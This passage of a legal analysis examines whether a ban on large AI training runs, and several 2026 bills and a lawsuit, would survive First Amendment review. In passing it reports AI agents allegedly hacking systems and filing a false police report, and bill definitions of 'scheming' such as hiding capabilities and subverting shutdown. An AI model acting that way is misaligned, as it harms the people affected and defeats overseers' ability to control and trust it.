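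These criticisms partly help the government. The sample statute counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a developer could not escape it by moving work to that stage. A developer can also make a model's perplexity look worse with almost no sacrifice, whereas using fewer operations usually requires one. But perplexity would reflect algorithmic improvements, which a count of operations ignores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter, whom Mowshowitz identifies with METR, who for this reason considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute. Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity limit would be useful despite its flaws, especially alongside other measures.

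Kaplan would add a measure of capability after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants third-party auditors inside the companies. Limits based on measures like these could fit the danger much better than a count of operations, because they could spare a large but harmless model and stop a small but dangerous one. However, a law that makes officials judge a model's outputs could look less content-neutral, and developers gain less from citing a milder alternative if they would challenge it on free-speech grounds too.

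### The case for acting before a model exists

The government's best reply to nearly all these alternatives is that a compute limit can apply earlier. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but no one can test the model until it exists. If the danger begins during training, or as soon as the company starts to use the model, a test at the end of training could come too late. Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as an initial filter partly because regulators need a measure that is available early. They also note that outsiders, such as cloud providers, can check how much compute a developer uses without learning its trade secrets.

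This reply works better against testing and liability than against licensing, which also happens before training. It is also less convincing against a limit based on loss, because developers can measure loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit. Kaplan acknowledges that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Most importantly, the reply shows why compute is a good trigger for government attention, but it doesn't show that every run above the trigger should be illegal, however careful the developer is.

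The government would have a stronger case if the ban were temporary. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold can trigger precautions right away, as long as regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary. Congress could forbid runs above the threshold for two years while requiring officials to study testing and licensing. Congress would need new evidence to renew the ban, and probably a new threshold, since a tenfold margin could be almost gone by then.

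## What ways of speaking would a ban leave open?

Even if a judge decides that the sample statute fits its purpose well enough, developers could still argue that it leaves no good substitute for what it takes away. Under the rule for time, place and manner restrictions, the government must leave open "ample alternative channels" for communication. None of O'Brien's four parts mentions other channels, and the Supreme Court did not list them as a requirement when it upheld the TikTok law.

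The O'Brien test doesn't expressly ask what other ways of speaking remain, but courts often do. This is partly because *Clark* treated O'Brien as nearly identical to the test for time, place, and manner restrictions, which does ask. In *City Council of Los Angeles v. Taxpayers for Vincent* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the city's interest was substantial and whether the burden on speech was no greater than necessary, much as O'Brien requires. It added that a restriction may be invalid if "the remaining modes of communication are inadequate." In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, New York's sound rules easily left ample channels because they did not ban any type of expression. A compute-threshold ban forbids training above the threshold outright, so the government would need to explain more fully what ways of speaking remain.

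### What each group would keep

Developers could still train any model below the threshold and publish research about larger ones. Since the sample statute forbids only training, they could also keep selling models they had trained above the threshold before the ban took effect. Those models would slowly go out of date, because later fine-tuning counts toward the limit and developers could not train them on recent events. Developers could still give them tools such as web search.

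Users could still use every legal model and speak in every way that doesn't involve AI. Researchers could develop theories about very large models, study existing ones and run smaller experiments, but they could not test predictions about models above the threshold. That would be a real loss for safety researchers who want to know whether a warning sign in small models gets worse in larger ones.

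How much a ban leaves open also depends on how many models fall above and below its compute threshold. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 were trained with that much.

| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 2 | Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 |
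| From 10^25 to 10^26 | 23 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B |
| Above 10^25, with no exact estimate | 8 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |
| Probably below 10^25, but uncertain | 22 | Kling, Seedance |

Some of these figures are rough. Epoch AI calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may have been under the limit. The list also leaves out Grok 4 and everything released since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that between 10 and 80 notable models would exceed 10^26 by 2027. It also reported that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23, a thousandth of the sample statute's limit. Most of those were below 10^25, even counting all 22 uncertain models as above it.

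Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That weakens the case for the threshold, but it helps the government on this question, because under a ban people could still write with some of the best models available.

### When a closed channel is acceptable

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions would support the government. One, *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986), concerned a city near Seattle that barred adult movie theaters within 1,000 feet of any home, church, park or school. That left 520 acres, just over five percent of the city. The theater owners said that businesses already occupied some of this land, that almost none of the rest was for sale or lease, and that no site was commercially viable. The Court replied that they had to "fend for themselves in the real estate market" like anyone else. It required the city only to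 leave them a reasonable opportunity to open a theater.

By that reasoning, developers could not win by showing that smaller models earn less money, or that matching a large model with less compute takes years of expensive research. But the theater owners could have shown the same films on another site, while a developer could not train the same model anywhere in the country.

In the other decision, *Vincent*, a candidate's supporters had posted dozens of campaign signs on public property in Los Angeles, which a city ordinance prohibited. The Court upheld the ordinance because the supporters could still speak and hand out leaflets in the same places, and nothing showed that signs on public property were a "uniquely valuable or important mode of communication." It also explained that a city may ban such signs but not leaflets because the signs are themselves the clutter, whereas leaflets become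 litter only when somebody drops them, and the city can punish that person instead. The government would compare the signs to a model that escapes its operators' control, and developers would compare the leaflets to a model that gives harmful advice.

### When the Court refuses to let a medium disappear

Developers would rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994). In December 1990, Margaret Gilleo of Ladue, a suburb of St. Louis, put up a lawn sign urging people to oppose war in the Persian Gulf. The city banned nearly all signs at private homes to prevent visual clutter, and argued that residents could use letters, flyers, phone calls, newspaper advertisements or bumper stickers instead.

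All nine justices ruled for Gilleo. They assumed the ordinance did not discriminate by content, but struck it down because it closed off a medium that was "both unique and important." A sign outside a house shows who is speaking, costs very little, and reaches the neighbors better than anything else. The justices rejected Ladue's long list of substitutes because none of them did all three.

The sample statute does better on each of these points. Readers don't learn who a speaker is from the size of the model that helped write the text. Smaller models are generally cheaper to use, and users can publish the results in the same places to the same audience. The Court also emphasized how long Americans had relied on signs at home, whereas models trained with more than 10^26 operations have existed only since 2025.

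The law in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schad v. Mount Ephraim* (1981) banned a much wider category of expression. A small New Jersey town's zoning ordinance prohibited all commercial live entertainment, including plays and concerts. The town fined the owners of an adult bookstore, who had a license for coin-operated film booths, after they added a live nude dancer. The Court reversed the convictions by seven votes to two. The town had suggested that films were an adequate substitute for live shows, but the Court answered that live entertainment has First Amendment protection of its own.

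In *Schad*, the town let three establishments continue to offer live music because they had done so before the ordinance, and the Court thought this undermined the claim that live entertainment was inherently a problem. The sample statute would likewise leave existing large models in use. That gives users more alternatives, but it also makes it harder for the government to explain why a new model of the same size would be too dangerous.

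The town also argued that people could find live entertainment nearby. The Court saw no evidence of this, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote separately that he would not expect his right to attend the theater to depend on what "nearby" Philadelphia allowed. A government lawyer who argued that Americans could use large models trained in China would face a similar objection. That argument would also conflict with the ban's purpose of keeping such models from existing.

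### A new medium or a better version of an old one?

Which of these two pairs of cases a court follows depends heavily on how it defines the medium at issue. The ban leaves writing completely open, and hundreds of models remain if the medium is AI-assisted writing. The ban eliminates a medium only if the court treats models above the threshold as a medium of their own.

It seems hard to argue that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are a distinct medium, since an essay written with a larger model is still an essay. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some people in the industry suspected that Grok 4 lacked other companies' better training methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that size is unimportant. Even so,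 a judge would have trouble calling Grok 4 a distinct medium.

Still, a large enough improvement can create a new medium. Suppose a law in the 1920s had limited the electrical equipment in movie theaters so that they could show only silent films. People could have kept making and watching films, but most of us would say the law had suppressed something new. Developers could argue that a future model might let one person make a feature film, or hold a conversation in a language that current models handle badly. Wealthy people can already hire a film crew or an interpreter, so the loss would fall mainly on people who can't afford to. The Court showed a similar concern for people with less money in *Ladue*, when it stressed how cheap a yard sign is, though in *Vincent* it had warned that this concern has "practical boundaries."

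Both sides would have trouble keeping their arguments consistent. The government would argue that the ban is necessary because models above the threshold can do things that smaller ones can't, but also that the smaller ones give people good enough alternatives. Both claims can be true if the dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, are different from the ones people use to express themselves. Developers would have to argue that smaller models are not good enough, after arguing that the threshold is a poor guide to what a model can do.

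### Is there a right to receive works that don't exist yet?

Users could add that the First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that Georgia could not punish a man just for having obscene films at home, partly because people have a right to receive information and ideas.

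In both cases, however, the material already existed. The pamphlets were at the post office and the films were in the drawer. The sample statute would instead prevent a model from being created.

A better precedent for users is *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995). Congress had barred federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. One challenger was a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion. The Court ruled for the employees and found that the law also burdened the public's right to read and hear what the employees "would otherwise have written and said." So the loss of future works can count against a law, even when nobody knows exactly what they would contain.

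The comparison is still imperfect. A lecture is plainly speech, while an untrained model is at most a tool that somebody might later use to speak. The employees had given lectures before, so the Court could tell roughly what audiences would miss. The Court also used a balancing test designed for public employees. The right to receive information would probably help users show that the ban burdens them, but it would not establish that the burden is too great.

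### A pause or a lower threshold

A temporary ban would leave more ways of speaking open than a permanent one, but American developers would fall further behind the longer it lasted. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued elsewhere, a two-year pause would leave American developers behind in training compute by a factor of 25 (5^2), and a five-year pause by a factor of 3,125 (5^5).

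Legal models would keep improving. If training efficiency tripled each year, then in about a year and a half a developer could match Grok 4 without exceeding 10^26 operations. The remaining channels would therefore become more useful, even as legal models fell further behind what developers could have built without the ban.

The precedents offer little guidance on how much a time limit helps. The city of Renton first imposed a moratorium on licensing sexually explicit businesses while a committee studied the problem, but the Supreme Court mentioned it without ruling on whether it was valid. Delay can be as bad as a ban when speech is urgent. The Gulf War began weeks after Gilleo put up her first sign, so a two-year wait would have made her message pointless. A training run is rarely tied to a date like that, which makes a pause easier to defend. But a judge would want to know how the pause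 would end, since a two-year pause that Congress renewed four times would last ten years.

A permanent ban would eventually block many models if one forecast is right. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 would exceed 10^25. These counts are worldwide, so an American law would block only some of the models.

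Lowering the threshold could change the legal answer more than making the ban permanent would. At 10^25, the statute would start to affect whole kinds of expression. Epoch AI found no image generators above that level but judged that three leading video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, were probably above it. Meta's Movie Gen was slightly below the threshold, and viewers preferred Sora and Veo 2 to it. Developers could still make video models under a 10^25 limit, but they could argue that the ban was holding back a new medium just as it became good enough to use.

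The government would probably lose this part of the case if the limit were 10^23. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches that limit after about 2.4 trillion tokens of training text. Reaching it in 100 days would take an estimated 23 chips, compared with 23,000 for 10^26, so a university department or a small company could do it. A ban at that level would stop hundreds of organizations from making new language models of any practical size, and existing models would go out of date. The government would have to argue, as Ladue did, that letters and phone calls are adequate substitutes.

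## How would the American bills and lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 fare?

The sample statute is simpler than anything that has come before Congress. The bills of 2025 and 2026 combine compute thresholds with licensing, mandatory testing, limits on construction or bans on particular abilities, so different parts of the same bill could face different levels of review. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit are asking a judge to freeze frontier AI without a new statute.

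All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in November's elections. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the party's agenda "on day one."

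### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, ban any system that shows certain warning signs, and pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running. Only the pause closely resembles the sample statute.

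Press accounts differ on what counts as advanced. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, gives a figure of 10^25 operations or more, taken from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Wilkins reports that the bill lets the department's Secretary define the term and adjust the threshold as the technology advances. Both could be right if 10^25 is the starting figure, which would make sense because the pause would begin immediately, before there was a Secretary to define the term.

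At a threshold of 10^25 operations, the pause would cover much smaller training runs than the sample statute would. A model with 100 billion active parameters would exceed the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text. On the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed, about 2,300 chips could complete that training in 100 days. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a threshold this low would stop many more harmless training runs, which is the main difficulty under *Ward*.

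The O'Brien test fits the pause well because compute triggers the pause, whatever a model is for. The sponsors' stated reasons also help the bill's defense. In announcing the bill, the Office of Senator Sanders described a ban on systems "that humanity cannot fully control," which is a concern about behavior, not ideas. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders also told reporters AI could endanger democratic institutions, and developers would cite that remark in response. Under *TikTok*, that remark alone would probably not change the result, since Sanders also warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

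The way the pause ends is a bigger problem. Stan reports that it would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. ByteDance could have lifted the TikTok ban by selling the app, but an AI developer could not speed up the department's hiring. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but those agencies already had staff. A department built from nothing could take years, and a President who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. A fixed end date would make the pause much easier to defend.

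An adjustable threshold would let officials respond to better training methods without waiting for Congress. But a Secretary with complete freedom could set the limit just below the next model of a company that had annoyed the President. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks, because a publisher might soften its coverage to please the mayor. A chatbot company could feel the same pressure. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the Secretary to base any change on published technical evidence.

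### A ban on superintelligence

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. As Stan describes the bill, a system is superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That definition includes no topic or opinion, so the O'Brien test could still apply. The ban also fits the danger more closely than a compute limit does, because a large but harmless translation model would remain legal.

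The wording needs more care. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short outline of Sanders and Casar's proposal, would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than beating people at most tasks. The outline also counts "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. A persuasive essay can undermine a government, and the First Amendment protects most such essays. If that phrase appeared in a criminal law, developers would have a good reason to call the law content-based. A reference to seizing control of weapons or infrastructure would be safer.

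A careful company could also violate a capability ban without knowing it until it ran the tests, whereas it can comply with the sample statute by stopping training early.

### The "precursor" traits

The broadest part of the bill may be its ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." According to Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

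Schlangen's main criticism is that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list. The sponsors might not mind, since they want companies to stop. But the word "possess" changes the constitutional case. If the sponsors are right about today's models, the trait ban would make companies get rid of them, whereas the sample statute would leave them in use. Users could then rely much more confidently on *Lamont* and *Stanley*, which concerned existing material.

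He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That objection seems weaker, because in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court accepted recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, as enough to punish someone for threatening speech. It is harder to say what risk a developer must notice. Almost any improvement "could lead to" superintelligence eventually, and it is unclear whether doubling the pace of model improvement, as METR estimated Anthropic had done, would count as "greatly" accelerating research. Due process requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, so developers could challenge this wording as too vague even if their free-speech claim failed.

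The traits would also fare differently under the third part of the O'Brien test. A model that hacks a computer or rewrites its own functions can do harm without anyone reading its output. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the capacity to deceive humans, both of which are harder to separate from speech.

The weapons trait depends on the information a model can give someone, so it resembles *Humanitarian Law Project*, where teaching a specific skill triggered the law, more closely than the sample statute does. The government would therefore have more trouble arguing that the O'Brien test applies, but it might still win because it has an obvious interest in stopping the spread of such weapons.

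The deception trait is the one most likely to lead to strict scrutiny, because an official could identify it only by reading what a model wrote and comparing it with the truth. Lies don't automatically fall outside the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, though no majority agreed on the level of review. A ban on the *capacity* to deceive goes further than a ban on lying, since a model that can write a convincing con artist for a novel could also write a convincing scam.

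The sponsors are presumably worried about AI systems that mislead the people supervising them. An older bill, S. 2938, addresses that more narrowly by defining "scheming behavior" as deceiving a system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. With that definition, the government could say it was protecting human control over a machine and had no interest in what the machine told the public. If Congress kept the broader wording, a court might strike down the deception trait and leave the others in force.

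Casar has also talked about a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. According to Reason, he thinks it might attract some Republican support. Such a bill would avoid the traits about weapons and deception and regulate a process inside AI companies. It would need to define recursive self-improvement, though, because the current bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Programmers already use AI to write and test code, so the definition would have to separate that work from what Congress fears.

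### Charters and penalties

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Roll Call reports that firms would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment, which raises the separate question of prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to stop a film. The Court relaxed those rules for content-neutral permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which upheld a permit requirement for large events in city parks, but it still required clear standards for officials and a way for applicants to challenge a refusal in court. This more lenient rule would probably apply to a charter that depended on security measures, but it would not apply to one that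 depended on whether officials liked a model's answers.

The penalties would make vague wording more dangerous, though they would not determine the level of review. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," presumably forced dissolution. Wilkins adds that employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years.

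That last penalty could restrict a lot of lawful work. A researcher convicted of helping with an illegal training run might be unable to build a small translation model for a charity. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, even though the state had a strong interest in protecting children. But the North Carolina law restricted speech directly. If making AI models is ordinary conduct, the government could compare the industry ban to barring a dishonest banker from working at a bank.

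### Testing before deployment

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) uses the sample statute's threshold of 10^26 operations but restricts developers much less. Developers of systems above the threshold would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the code, training data, weights and other information the program needed. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

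Under the bill, training could continue at any size. The department could not refuse to approve a system for failing a test, because deployment would depend on taking part in the program, not on the test results. The bill would therefore burden expression far less than a ban. Its process for changing the threshold is also more careful than that of the adjustable threshold Wilkins describes. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

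However, the bill comes closer to restricting speech than the sample statute does in one respect, because it defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system. Publishing a model online for anyone to study looks more like the conduct in the encryption cases than running a training program in a private data center does, so a university that wanted to publish a large model might have a better free-speech claim than a company that wanted to train one. Mark and Scher's view that weights are not protected speech would help the government, but no binding precedent settles the question.

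Developers could also object to handing over their training data and code. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision for the California charities shows that requiring even a confidential report to the government can be unconstitutional if officials collect much more than they use. S. 2938 covers materials "necessary to carry out the program," which should help the government defend it, but the defense would be weaker if the agency demanded all their data and code from every developer.

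The bill would give the department 90 days to set up the program but doesn't delay the ban on deployment. Read literally, it could stop a company from releasing a large model before there was a program to join, though a court would probably avoid that reading. The bill also doesn't specify how much a developer must do to "participate." If officials decided that participation meant waiting for the tests to finish, with no deadline, the testing rule could become a licensing system without the usual safeguards.

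The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could affect whether a later ban survives in court. It requires the department to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days, based on test results, and to update the plan every year. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. A ban that followed would have the kind of record the Court wanted in *Turner*, and Congress could show that it had tried something milder. If Congress goes straight to a ban, developers can point out that it had this milder option and never tried it.

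LegisLetter lists no floor debate on the bill so far. The bill's main idea has spread a little. A summary from Senator Blackburn's office describes a testing program with the same name in a wider package that also covers children's online safety.

### A halt to data center construction

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) (S. 4214) regulates buildings. It would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers, defined as either sites that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, or sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or server racks that draw very high power.

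The moratorium on construction is further removed from speech than any limit on training. A company could still use every data center it already had. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 20-megawatt site could run roughly 14,000 chips and reach 10^26 operations in about five and a half months. The moratorium would make computing scarcer and more expensive, but it wouldn't make any particular model illegal. The government could therefore cite *Arcara* to argue that a construction rule needs no free-speech review.

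The definition based on power and cooling suits that argument better. The other definition names AI, so developers might compare it to a law against building printing plants, which nobody would accept as an ordinary construction rule. The analogy isn't perfect, since an AI data center may be used mainly to screen X-rays or predict the weather, but Congress could avoid the dispute by using only the power and cooling definition.

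The findings in S. 4214 quote a question from a 2023 open letter: "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" Developers would cite this as evidence that Congress wanted to control what AI says. But the bill's drafters did not write the question, and the findings are mostly about lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction. Elsewhere, the bill cites electricity costs and climate change as reasons to regulate data centers. Those concerns have nothing to do with expression, and a judge would readily accept that they are real.

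The moratorium would be hard to end. Congress would first have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, let communities reject data centers and ensure union jobs. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Congress could always repeal the act, but the moratorium could easily last many years. If a court applied the O'Brien test, it might ask why a ban meant to keep AI safe should continue until the industry had strong union contracts. The bill's supporters could reply that protecting workers is also an important interest. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* records no progress on the bill after its introduction in March 2026.

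### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that lets private plaintiffs ask a judge to stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five such practices: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance. No court had ruled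 on the suit by mid-November.

The First Amendment applies even though the plaintiffs are private groups, because a court order is an act of government. The Supreme Court said so in *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, the case about the newspapers' broken promise.

The companies have defenses that don't involve speech. California requires a private plaintiff under this statute to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court has let an organization meet that requirement by diverting resources to fight a harmful practice, so the nonprofits may meet it too. It looks harder for them to show that developing the models violates an existing law. Hacking is already a crime, but no statute clearly forbids building a very capable AI model. If one did, Sanders and Casar would not need their bill. For the practices that involve development, the plaintiffs may therefore depend heavily on nuisance law,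 which courts have traditionally used against things like polluting factories and disorderly buildings.

The plaintiffs do have some striking evidence. The complaint alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes a statement from Anthropic's stock-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That statement could be especially helpful in winning an injunction, because judges normally grant one only when paying damages later would not repair the harm.

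But the plaintiffs would have to prove their case without the deference that Congress received in *Turner* and *TikTok*. The judge would have to decide whether frontier development really is too dangerous to continue.

### Why an injunction faces a stricter rule

If the court accepted that training is partly expressive, it would apply the standard for content-neutral injunctions from *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), which is stricter than the ordinary O'Brien test. In that case, a Florida judge had ordered anti-abortion protesters not to block a clinic. When they continued to get in the way, the judge issued a broader order that limited their noise and kept them 36 feet from the clinic's entrances and driveway. The order also barred them from approaching unwilling patients within 300 feet of the clinic and restricted protests within 300 feet of staff members' homes.

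The Supreme Court held that an injunction like this must "burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest." This test is stricter than the one in *Ward*, under which a statute fails only if it burdens *substantially* more speech than necessary. Chief Justice William Rehnquist gave two reasons for the difference. A statute reflects a legislature's choice about what society needs, while an injunction is a remedy for something particular people have done or threatened. Injunctions also carry a greater risk of censorship, because a judge can restrict one group and leave everyone else unrestricted.

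The Court examined the injunction in *Madsen* closely. It upheld the noise limits and most of the 36-foot zone, partly because an earlier, milder order had failed. It struck down both 300-foot zones, suggesting that a smaller zone around staff members' homes, with limits on the time and number of protesters, might have been enough. In *Clark*, though, the Court had dismissed similar suggestions as second-guessing the Park Service. Justice Antonin Scalia and two other justices wanted strict scrutiny for the *Madsen* injunction, while Justice John Paul Stevens thought injunctions deserved more lenient review than statutes.

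A complete freeze on frontier AI would have trouble meeting this standard. Reports also differ on how broad a halt the nonprofits want. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) says they want to block further development of the most advanced models, whereas Swenson says they want the companies to stop developing or deploying new models. An order covering all new models could stop Google from training a small model that identifies birds. Either order would bind only the companies in the lawsuit and leave their competitors free to continue, the selective treatment that worried Rehnquist.

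A narrower order would have a much better chance. The judge could forbid the companies from running agents with internet access until they fixed the security failures behind the known incidents. That would resemble the clinic's 36-foot zone, because it would respond to specific things the defendants' systems had done. Florida has asked for something in between in its own lawsuit against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that the state wants a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in November. If a court issued an order like that and it didn't work, the case for a full freeze would be stronger, as the case for the second order was in *Madsen*.

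OpenAI has said it paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and will not resume until it has more safeguards. The company could argue that the pause makes an injunction unnecessary. Courts are usually wary of that argument because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over.

One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, may also have to explain why it changed its approach. In September, it praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse their ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary," according to Roll Call. Two months later, it asked for a freeze. The companies would quote the September statement as evidence that milder measures exist. The Alliance could answer that the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents in its complaint became public only in October.

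*Madsen* would help the companies only if they first persuaded the court that training is expressive. In *Arcara*, a bookstore also faced a closure order under a nuisance law, and the First Amendment did not protect it because the order targeted ordinary conduct.

A separate lawsuit could affect all of these disputes. Bot Mutiny mentions a complaint, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that claim succeeded, the government could argue that a voluntary agreement between companies was not a realistic alternative to a law, because the companies could not legally make one.

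For the measures that affect training, the table assumes that a court finds training at least partly expressive.

| Measure | Trigger | Likely level of review | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Training compute, reportedly 10^25 operations at first | O'Brien test | It has a low threshold and no fixed end date |
| Same bill: superintelligence ban | Performance beyond humans in most tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | Probably the O'Brien test | Developers may not know they have crossed the line until after training |
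| Same bill: precursor traits | Any one of six traits | O'Brien test for hacking; possibly strict scrutiny for deception | It could outlaw existing models, and the deception trait depends on what a model says |
| Same bill: charter | Building or selling advanced AI | Rules on permits and prior restraints | Officials may have too much discretion |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | Intermediate scrutiny at most | It doesn't define participation, and it covers open-source releases |
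| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading an AI data center | Probably no free-speech review | One definition singles out AI, and the moratorium is hard to end |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A court order against five companies | *Madsen* | No statute clearly forbids frontier development, and a narrower order might work |
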